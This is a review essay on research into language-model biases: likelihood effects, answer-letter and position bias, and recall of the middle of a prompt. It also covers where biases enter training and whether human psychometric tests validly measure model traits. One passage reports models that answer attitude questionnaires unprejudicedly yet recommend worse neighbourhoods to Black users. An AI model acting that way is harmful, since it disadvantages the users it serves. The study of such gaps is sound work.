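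These experiments changed the questions but not the training, so they directly show only that likelihood affects accuracy. We have to infer that next-token training is the cause. The inference is strong because McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training task, and it is hard to see what else would make a shift of 12 so much harder than a shift of 13.

Training a model to reason weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but a gap reappeared when the tasks got harder. For example,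 when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

Models make another kind of error because they produce text one token at a time and cannot go back and change what they have written. In one of the 2023 examples, a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. When asked to answer first and explain afterwards, GPT-4 said that the pen cost $1.25. Its explanation correctly put the pencil at $2.25, but then wrongly subtracted $2 to get $1.25, matching its earlier answer. When asked to explain first, it correctly answered 25 cents. The tempting answer for a person is 50 cents, so GPT-4's error was not human-like.

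Likelihood also affects how people read. They read predictable sentences more easily, and when they see "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be better at ignoring likelihood in a mechanical task such as decoding, but did not test human participants.

### Letters and places in a list

In multiple-choice questions, some models favour particular options whatever the question. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On 1,000 exam questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

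A model that behaves like this could be favouring the letter A or whichever option comes first. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and in another test they removed the letters. They measured the bias by how much accuracy varied with the position of the right answer. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of its bias came from the letters. But the 30-billion-parameter Llama still had a marked position effect without letters, and removing them slightly increased the imbalance in two Llama 2 models on some exams.

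Zheng and colleagues found that models of different sizes trained on the same text did not share a pattern of favourite letters. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that some letters are more often correct in the training text. They speculate that the bias depends on a combination of training data, model size and training settings. So the experiment shows that letters trigger much of the bias, but not how the models came to have it.

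When models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, they also place the right answer unevenly. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tend to put it at A and versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek at B, while almost every model underuses D. Removing the letters made the models put the right answer first even more often, so letters do not always make position bias worse.

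An option's letter should affect a model's answer less when the model is surer of the content. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of an answer as the product of a weight for the letter and a weight for the content, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model gives A twice the weight of B. If the content alone would give one option a probability of 95%, the model chooses that option 97% of the time when it is A and 90% when it is B. If the content leaves the model undecided, the figures are 67% and 33%.

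This would explain why recent results seem to conflict. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98 to 99% of 1,037 law school admission questions correctly, and shuffling the options made no meaningful difference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses judgement questions that have no agreed answer. On its arms control questions, which had two options in random order, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time and Claude 54.7%, while Gemini showed no position effect. On another set of two-option questions, none of the three showed a position effect. An exam on which a model scores almost perfectly is therefore a poor test for position effects.

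Scoring methods may also exaggerate the bias. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token, without letting the models write a reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that models trained to follow instructions are more consistent in their written answers than this method suggests.

Human survey respondents are also sensitive to the order of options. Research cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, finds that people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, though some researchers think the effect hardly matters in practice. That research concerns an option's place in the list, so it doesn't show whether people also prefer particular option letters.

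### The middle of a long prompt

Models also make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an experiment in which Liu and others gave models a set of documents, one of which held the answer to a question. GPT-3.5 and Claude did best when that document came near the beginning or the end. Similarly, people who memorise a list of words remember the first words (the primacy effect) and the last words (the recency effect) best.

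The design of the models explains part of this. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's representation by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention cannot use later tokens, a restriction called causal masking. Most designs also pass part of each token's representation directly to the next layer through residual connections.

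A text of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose a model has learned nothing yet, so each token averages its own representation with those of all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three, and the second is half made of the first. When the third token averages again in the second layer, all three representations contain some of the first token, so the first token's share rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%. The table shows how much each token contributes to the final representation of the third, which the model uses to predict what comes next.

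| Design | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with half of each representation passed straight on | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row already has the U shape, with the middle token contributing least. Chowdhury derives a general formula for long texts. If x is a token's place in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence after H layers of attention alone is

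(ln(1/x))<sup>H−1</sup> / (H−1)!

With one layer, influence equals 1 at every position in the text. With two layers, it is about 2.3 a tenth of the way in, 0.7 halfway through and 0 at the end. Further layers concentrate influence at the start even more. Residual connections add a spike in influence at the last token.

To check the theory, Chowdhury measured each position's influence, meaning how strongly a small change there affects the final output, in a 24-layer Qwen2 model whose weights were random numbers. The U shape was present before any training. The fully trained version kept it, with extra peaks where one document ended and another began. Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures how accurately a model retrieves facts.

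In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks and measured their accuracy. Each network saw eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a target. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks were more accurate when it came first, and adding layers increased this advantage. When the match was always first or last during training, networks with information about word order were least accurate when it was in the middle. So the architecture alone can produce a preference for early material, and skewed training data can produce a U-shaped accuracy curve.

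These are real interventions, but they were done on networks far simpler than a chatbot. Wu and colleagues' mathematical analysis, which leaves out residual connections, implies that the first token's influence eventually overwhelms that of all the others. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that this does not happen in large modern models.

What a model has to recall during training also affects its biases. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on two tasks that psychologists use to study human memory. In free recall, the model is given 64 nouns and has to reproduce all of them in any order. In the running span task, it has to reproduce only the last few. Models trained on free recall recalled almost everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list, as people do. Models trained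 on running span recalled the end best. When trained on both tasks, GPT-2 models developed the U shape, recalling the beginning and end of the list better than the middle, while the Llama model still made almost no errors but began its recall from either end.

Salvatore and colleagues also trained other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right, began recall at the start of the list too, while T5, which reads the list in both directions before answering, began anywhere. They then disrupted "attention sinks", early tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. This eliminated the primacy effect and harmed free recall, but did not affect running span.

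Not all models trained on ordinary text show both the primacy and recency effects found in human memory. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports a primacy effect in every model tested but a recency effect in only some. Two versions of the Pythia model family differed on recency, so the effect may depend on details of training.

Attention does not predict models' choices from lists of options well, so it is a weak explanation for position effects there. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with one correct answer among as many as 160 options. With 80 options, a small Llama model spread its attention fairly evenly and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini attended more to later options, yet both chose early options too often. If a model favoured a wrong option when the right answer was missing from the list, including the right answer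 was less likely to change its choice when that answer came late.

Length was not the main problem either, because adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text did not cause the same loss of accuracy as adding options. Comparing the options in small groups, or shuffling them several times and combining the answers, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. These results are good evidence that the comparison itself goes wrong in long lists, but Lin and colleagues do not claim a full causal explanation.

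### Imitation of human text

Most of a model's training text comes from people, so a model that predicts it well might reproduce people's mistakes. A good candidate is the content effect in reasoning, where people accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. For example, in the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers," the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers, because cats also need water.

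Lampinen, Dasgupta and others (2024), in *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, found that the content of a reasoning problem affects models' answers, as it does people's. Grzankowski and colleagues cite this work as a sign that models use heuristics that at least function like human ones. They also give the example of the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller models often gave the same answer, apparently because the question resembled one they had learned.

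Imitation of human writing is a plausible cause of such errors, but their resemblance to human errors does not prove it. A model might learn that believable statements usually follow one another in text, and rely on that when judging an argument, without having seen a person reason badly. A direct test would compare two models trained on the same text, except with the faulty reasoning removed for one of them. Nobody in this literature has run that test. A weaker test is to check whether an error is present before post-training begins, as it should be if the model copied it from the training text.

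### Post-training

The results of that weaker test are mixed. Researchers had found some cognitive biases in models that had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But in *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and others found that models trained to follow instructions often had stronger biases than the same models before that training.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives bias scores for two open models, OLMo and T5. The scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model has the bias seen in people. The certainty effect is the tendency to give extra weight to guaranteed outcomes. Belief bias is the content effect described above.

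| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Belief bias was close to zero in both models before the instruction training and large afterwards, when OLMo's bias on valid arguments was the reverse of the human one. This is evidence against the idea that the models simply copied belief bias from their training text. It is not conclusive, since a model that has not learned to follow instructions may score near zero because it barely responds to the question.

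The new instructions might have introduced the biases or brought out tendencies each model already had. To find out which, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data for two models, T5 and OLMo. The standard data for T5 is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo's is Tulu-2, a set of conversations. The researchers trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random settings, and measured 32 biases.

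For most of these biases, the score compares answers to two versions of a prompt. To test for anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of a budget the model would allocate to some purpose. The other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. If the second version produces higher allocations, the model gets a positive score.

Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between models. Models trained on the same instructions should lie close together if the instruction data determined the biases, while models that shared the same pretraining should lie close together if pretraining did.

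| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The pretrained model clearly affected the biases more than the instruction data did. This is the best evidence so far about where cognitive biases enter a model, because the experimenters changed the training itself. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared instruction data.

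The conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining needs qualifying. Models with the same origin are almost as far apart as models with different origins, so the groups overlap a good deal. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the swap cannot separate the effects of these differences. The retrained models also were not close copies of the originals. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used a cheaper training method and a small part of the Flan data, and the retrained models' average bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the originals (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

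The swap also compared one set of instructions with another, whereas *Instructed to Bias* compared models with and without instruction training. Both findings can therefore be right. Instruction training may strengthen a bias whose direction depends mostly on the pretrained model.

Neither study settles whether human-like preferences arise because newer and larger models rely more on training with human ratings, as Bini and colleagues conjecture. Flan and Tulu-2 use examples instead of ratings. Bini and colleagues also conjecture that larger models answer belief questions more rationally because they have more data and computing power with which to learn statistical facts. Their experiments could not test either idea because the models they compared differed in many ways at once. A proper test of the first idea would measure one model's preferences immediately before and after training on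 ratings.

Moral dilemmas provide more evidence about post-training. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models prefer inaction more strongly than people do. People tend to prefer it too, judging harm they allow less severely than harm they cause. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people did not.

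An experimenter has to vary the wording to distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no". Suppose a nurse has seen a colleague make a dangerous mistake. If the question is "Should she report it?", either tendency could produce a "no". If the question is "Should she keep quiet?", a preference for inaction leads to "yes", while a tendency to say "no" still leads to "no". A model that answers "no" to both questions has given contradictory advice. Someone who used only the first wording would mistake part of the tendency to say "no" for a moral preference.

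Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which might make "no" a more likely reply to any question about a doubtful act. This explanation is a guess, and confirming it would require retraining the model without the refusals.

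### Preference for machine-written text

Models increasingly judge text written by other models, and they tend to favour it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites a finding by Laurito and others that models prefer text by language models to text by people. It also cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models rate their own writing above that of other models, even when human judges consider the texts equally good. The human judgement matters because preferring machine-written text would not be a bias if that text were better.

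A model may prefer its own writing because it rates probable text more highly, and its own text consists of tokens to which it assigned a high probability when generating them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this preference as self-serving, which suggests a motive like a person's wish to think well of their own work, but the explanation based on probability is simpler and requires no such motive. Post-training could add to the effect by teaching several companies' models a similar style and rewarding it.

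Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing and found that self-preference was stronger in the models that recognised it better. This suggests that whatever makes a text identifiable as the model's own also makes the model rate it highly. The experiment does not show whether that is likelihood, style or something else.

Training data may partly explain models' general preference for machine-written text, although Marin-Llobet and colleagues think it is an unlikely source. They are probably right that models did not copy the preference from people. But a preference for likely text would produce it even if the training data contained no example of anyone preferring a machine's writing.

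### Do human-like biases have human-like causes?

The best argument that human and model biases share causes comes from memory. Salvatore and colleagues draw on research that treats primacy and recency, the tendencies to remember the first and last items on a list best, as sensible responses to what people need to remember. Recent information is more likely to be needed again, and people forget at a rate that matches how quickly topics stop recurring in news articles and emails. When every item on a list matters equally, theoretical analysis suggests that favouring the beginning is the best strategy. Models trained on similar tasks developed similar biases without being programmed to. Because this explanation depends on the task rather than on how the system works, it can apply to both brains and computer programs.

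Grzankowski and colleagues suggest another parallel. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. The usual explanation is that related words activate one another in memory. Some false statements by language models look similar, because they consist of plausible material closely associated with the topic.

Even in these cases the causes match only partly. A person recalling 64 words must hold them in a limited memory, whereas a model has the whole list in its prompt. T5 learned the same free recall task but did not start its recall from the beginning of the list, so the task alone does not produce primacy. An untrained network has the U shape before it has any task to adapt to. Causal masking has a loose human counterpart, since a listener cannot use later words to interpret earlier ones until the later words arrive. But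 people do not have layers that repeatedly average everything they have heard so far.

The usual explanation for many other human biases is that people who are short of time or attention fall back on familiar choices. Models also do better on familiar material, but what is familiar to a model depends on how often it occurred in the training text. Shifting letters by 12 places takes a person about as much effort as shifting them by 13, so if effort were the cause, a model should do about equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues instead found a large difference in GPT-4, as an explanation based on training statistics predicts. Where nobody has run a test that can distinguish the two explanations, a human-like answer from a model is weak evidence of a human-like cause.

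Marin-Llobet and colleagues accept that models acquired many biases from people, but reject the idea that models merely mirror their training data. They argue that models usually exaggerate human biases, that newer models are often more biased than older ones, and that the data cannot explain some of the models' biases. In one experiment they cite, models came to favour some invented social groups over others, although the groups' members were equally good candidates.

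Much of their evidence concerns prejudice, such as harsher judgements of people who write in African American English, and does not automatically apply to errors about probability or risk. The findings on cognitive biases are mixed. The newer models that Bini and colleagues tested had more human-like preferences but more rational beliefs than their predecessors, and Knipper and colleagues found less bias in larger models. "Amplification" fairly describes the results on moral dilemmas and GPT-4's framing effect in the lung cancer case, but not models in general.

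A model may also have inherited a bias from people even if it shows that bias more strongly than they do. GPT-4, for example, may have looked more extreme than doctors partly because its answers varied less.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' claim that cleaner training data will not be enough is better supported. The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained still favoured early items when nothing in the data encouraged it. Preferences for a letter or for the answer "no" have no obvious source in human prejudice that a developer could filter out. To trace such biases, Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to give independent auditors copies of each model from successive stages of training. Researchers could also use those copies to find out whether human ratings gave the models in Bini and colleagues' study their human-like preferences.

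## Does a test calibrated on people measure the same thing in a model?

A person and a language model can give the same answer for different reasons, so a test written for people may measure something else in a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have no good grounds for inferring human traits from a model's scores on such tests, and should develop new tests for AI systems. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

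Their argument has three premises:

1. A test score has a meaning because psychologists have studied how people's answers relate to a trait and to behaviour.
2. That meaning carries over to another group only if the test works in the same way there.
3. For language models, researchers have either not checked this or found that it does not hold.

If the premises are right, a model's score does not show that the model has the human trait. It also gives no reason to expect the model to behave like a person with the same score.

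### How a score gets its meaning

Psychologists call the unobserved trait behind a test score, such as extraversion, a "construct". To measure one, they write statements that people with more of the trait should agree with, and give the statements to a large sample of people. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find sets of answers that rise and fall together. Answers about extraversion should form one set and answers about anxiety another. The psychologists replace statements that do not fit, test the revised set on new respondents and check whether the scores predict behaviour.

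This work is evidence of construct validity, meaning that the scores reflect the trait in question. Lin (2027) stresses in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. The same test can be valid for one group and useless for another. Sühr and colleagues give the example of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which nobody would use to assess young children.

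A personality test could fail on a model in two ways. The scoring was based on people's answers, and a model's answers may relate to the trait differently. Or the trait may not exist in the model at all, since theories of personality describe differences among people, who have bodies and social lives. Lin gives the example of a model that agrees with "I worry about the future". Human anxiety presupposes a lasting self that bad things can happen to, and nobody has established that current models have one.

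### Measurement invariance

The simplest model of a test answer is

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is scaled so that the average person is at 0. The intercept is then the average person's answer, and the loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a momentary mood.

In this invented example, a test of caution has two statements, "I am careful with money" and "I take risks with money". Respondents rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreeing with the second statement indicates less caution, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. For people, the intercept is 3 on both statements and the loading is 0.8 on the first and −0.8 on the second. The model tends to agree with everything, so its intercept is 4 and its loading is 0 on both. The table ignores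 error.

| | Careful person (trait 1.25) | Average person (trait 0) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am careful with money" | 3 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 4 | 3 | 4 |
| "I take risks with money" | 3 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second answer after reversal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Score (average of first and reversed second) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On the first statement, the model gives the same answer as the careful person, so a researcher who applied the human formula would calculate a trait level of (4 − 3)/0.8 = 1.25. On the whole test, the model gets the same score as the average person. Neither match shows how cautious the model is, because it would give these answers at any level of the trait.

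Real models sometimes behave like this. Lin cites a finding that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. On a common test of the "Big Five" personality traits, human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on the same five-point scale. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that always picks the same option can therefore look like an ordinary person to a researcher who compares only averages.

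Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. If X is the answers, ξ the trait, y any level of it and g a group, the condition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know a respondent's level of the trait, knowing their group does not help us predict their answers. The condition fails in the example because a respondent at trait 0 answers 3 if human and 4 if a model.

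A weaker version of the condition requires only equal loadings, which means the trait affects the answers equally strongly in both groups. A difference in intercepts could still make one group look more cautious than it is. Researchers can't observe the trait directly, so they estimate the loadings and intercepts separately for each group and test whether they differ.

### Does invariance hold for language models?

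Sühr and colleagues illustrate such a comparison with one statement from the Big Five test, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. It is supposed to measure only open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, and its loadings on the other four traits were all below 0.3. When the researchers gave the test 100 times to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, the statement's loading was 0.25 on open-mindedness and 0.24 on neuroticism. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation among people and about 6% among GPT-4's runs.

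The 470 people in this comparison had different personalities, whereas the 100 runs came from one model and differed only through random sampling. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of open-mindedness, that trait could not explain any differences between runs, even if it influenced every answer. GPT-4 also answered 18 of the 60 statements identically in every run, so Sühr and colleagues had to leave those out. The experiment shows that runs of one model cannot stand in for a sample of people, but GPT-4 could still have the trait.

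Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is debatable. They also report that earlier experiments introduced variety in other ways, such as by telling the model to play different characters, and still did not find invariance.

A systematic review, *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of studies. It compares the problem to one in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers have used a test from one culture in another without checking that the trait means the same in both. In one of the reviewed studies, Peereboom and others gave models a test of six personality traits and did not find the six factors that appear in people. Models' descriptions of their own values did not fit the standard theory of human values either, although values inferred from their free writing fitted it better.

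The main contrary evidence comes from Serapio-García and others, who found that a personality test was reliable and valid for some larger models trained to follow instructions, and that the scores predicted how the models did on a later task. But the researchers created variety by assigning characters in the prompt, and a model told to be outgoing can follow that instruction in both the questionnaire and the task. This shows that a questionnaire can detect an assigned character, which is useful, but it does not show what the questionnaire measures when nobody has assigned one.

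So the third premise is well supported for several tests of personality and values, but the question is open for most other tests. The conclusion about behaviour needs separate evidence, because a test can work differently in models and people and still predict what models do, just as a badly labelled thermometer can still show which of two rooms is warmer.

### Attitude tests and behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established attitude tests and checked whether the scores predicted the models' behaviour in tasks that real users might set.

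| Attitude | Test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 statements | Writing reference letters for 24 women and 24 men |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 questions | Recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users |
| Moral values | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 30 questions | Giving advice on 227 dilemmas |

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and 15 open models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. Each model took every test five times.

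Jung and colleagues first checked reliability, meaning whether the answers stay the same when nothing important changes. They reworded the statements, changed the colon at the end of the prompt to a question mark, and reversed the order of the answer options. For six of the models, the table shows the share of answers on the sexism test that stayed the same.

| Model | Reworded | New punctuation | Reversed options |
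|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 87% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 100% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68% | 96% | 91% |

Rewording changed many of the models' answers, but it also changes people's. Most models were within the range that Jung and colleagues found among 144 people who took both versions. Earlier research found that reversing the options has little or no effect on people, but it changed Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to about four statements in five. Random variation cannot explain this, because the same model kept nearly all its answers when only the punctuation changed.

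In the next check, the tests related to one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, and two other expected relationships appeared with correlations of 0.43 and −0.37. With only 17 models, even the largest of these correlations falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The scores did not predict behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations between test and task were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. For moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. One model could not follow the task instructions, so these comparisons cover 16 models.

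The racism result is the most convincing. Jung and colleagues gave each model 200 prompts about moving to one of ten American cities, in which the user was either Black or white. The model had to recommend five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The researchers scored each neighbourhood by adding up seven standardised indicators, such as income and unemployment, and calculated how much better the recommendations to white users were. The gap ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, Google's smallest model in the study, to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, which is equivalent to almost half a standard deviation on every indicator. Scores differed much more between models than between runs of the same model, so the ranking is fairly dependable.

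The sexism result is weaker. Jung and colleagues counted words associated with stereotypes of men and women and calculated a score, where 1 means no difference between letters about men and letters about women. All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, a range so narrow that random variation could easily change their order. Ordinary grammar also raises every model's score. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", and letters about women use "her" where letters about men use "his".

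Unreliable answers might explain a weak correlation, but they would not explain a strong negative one, because random error pulls correlations towards zero. According to Lin, a test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot have a correlation with anything else above √0.40, or about 0.63.

Model size offers a better explanation. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but show a larger gap in their recommendations. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about race or gender trigger safeguards that an ordinary request for help does not. Knowledge of the neighbourhoods probably matters too, because a model that lacked it and chose at random would show a gap close to zero. Gemma 3 1B's small gap may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge rather than fairness.

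Jung and colleagues used one task for each attitude and did not give the tasks to people, so another task might have produced a different result. Even so, a company that used the racism test to choose one of these models for housing advice could easily have picked one of the worst.

### From attitudes to cognitive biases

The lesson does not necessarily apply to tests of cognitive bias. An attitude test asks respondents to report their views, which may differ from how they act, while a bias test makes them perform a task. A model that disagrees with a sexist statement may still write a sexist job reference. But if a model rates "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", its answer is itself an example of the bias being tested. Developers also have more reason to train models against offensive opinions than against, say, anchoring, although models may have memorised the standard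 answers to famous bias questions.

The first premise also fits bias tests less well. Kahneman and Tversky did not design the paired gambles to rank individuals against a population. Switching between the two questions would be a bias even if most people did not switch.

But some of the problems carry over. The order of the options can affect answers to a bias question just as it affects answers to an attitude test, and a short textbook problem may be as remote from an agent's daily work as a questionnaire is. A bias battery is a fixed set of questions that each target one known bias. How much these problems matter depends on whether a researcher uses the battery to show that a model breaks a norm, to explain why it does so, or to predict what it will do in deployment.

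### Showing that a model breaks a norm

Norms such as Bayes' rule apply to any respondent, so we don't need measurement invariance to judge whether an answer is wrong. The right answer to the disease question is 50%, whoever is answering. The same goes for dominance, the rule against choosing an option that can never turn out better than another and may turn out worse. Even without a theory of how a program thinks, we can say it has made a mistake if it would rather bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller than on her being a bank teller, at the same stake and prize.

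The researcher does have to make sure that the model is answering the question to which the norm applies. Lin describes an experiment in which Gui and Toubia asked a model about buying a product at various prices. As the price rose from a low level, the model at first became more likely to buy. This apparent error came from a reasonable inference about missing information. The model had treated a price of $8 instead of $5 as a sign that competitors' prices and past prices were different too. When Gui and Toubia explained what the experiment was varying, the model's demand became plausible. Similarly, students may have understood "probability" in the Linda problem in an everyday sense.

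A correct answer is also weaker evidence of ability than it seems. Strachan and others, whose work Lin reviews, gave Llama 2 70B tests of understanding other people's thoughts. It did poorly on most of them but better than people and GPT-4 at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker does not know something. When the researchers added stories in which the speaker probably did know, the model still said that the speaker did not. It had been right on the original stories because it leaned towards that answer. In the same way, a model that favours one answer could get a perfect score on a badly balanced set of bias tests.

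### Explaining the error

Sühr and colleagues' argument is strongest against using a human test to explain a model's behaviour. Terms such as "loss aversion" and "representativeness" come with theories about how people think. When a model gives the typical human answer, the term may describe it conveniently, but the answer alone does not show that the theory applies to the model.

It is not even clear that a battery measures one tendency in different models. Item response theory, a standard method for analysing tests, gives the probability of a correct answer as

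P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply it separates more able respondents from less able ones. As long as a is positive, a more able respondent is more likely to answer any given question correctly.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B's answers to Bini and colleagues' questions about sample size do not fit this formula, because each model was always right on a question that the other always got wrong. If the questions worked in the same way for both models, each would need a higher ability than the other to take sample size into account, which is impossible. This is only a small set of questions, but it shows that invariance can fail between two language models before anyone compares them with people.

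In *Machine Psychometrics*, a conceptual paper from an AI company, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) recommend bias batteries as probes, while accepting that the mechanisms in models differ from those in people. A battery can reveal, for example, that a model's reasoning fails when the user mentions a misleading number or claims authority, which an ordinary accuracy test may miss. On this view, researchers can use a battery to find a pattern but need other experiments to explain it.

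Those experiments are easier to run on models than on people. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can change a model's training data or the order of the options and observe the effect on the same model, which has no memory of earlier trials. The instruction-swapping experiment by Itzhak and colleagues is an example.

### Predicting what a model will do

Economists might reply that they never needed the trait. They study revealed preferences, which they infer from choices rather than from what people say about themselves. If an AI agent reliably refuses a certain gamble, it makes no difference to its owner whether the agent has anything like a human fear of loss. With enough consistent choices, an economist could even estimate a utility function for the agent.

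This is a good answer to the charge of reading human traits into machines, but predicting an agent's investments from its answers to a battery still requires assuming that it chooses the same way in both settings. Lin describes one reason it might not. If the prompt does not make the task clear, a model may calculate average winnings when the researcher wanted to measure its attitude to risk, but if the prompt explains too much, the test may measure only how well the model follows instructions. An agent at work has its own instructions, which could push its choices either way.

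In Bini and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Pro's forecasts five steps ahead were worse than its answers to the textbook questions about beliefs would have led someone to expect.

A test can predict behavior even if it works differently in models than in people, as long as models with different scores behave differently in the setting that matters. Researchers can check this by giving many models both the test battery and the work, as Jung and colleagues did with attitudes. The bias studies described so far did not make that comparison, so we do not know how well such batteries predict behavior.

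A test battery might still be useful for ranking models, even if the exact scores mean little. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can do this. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. However, this stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, and chatbots from different companies have not. This is a reason to be careful with rankings like the one of 45 models in Knipper and colleagues' study.

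Another defence of human tests is that nothing else is as well developed. Psychologists have spent decades finding out which features of a question lead people astray, and starting again would waste that work. Sühr and colleagues allow for some reuse, since they expect some traits of models to overlap with human ones. But the scoring and interpretation need new evidence for models.

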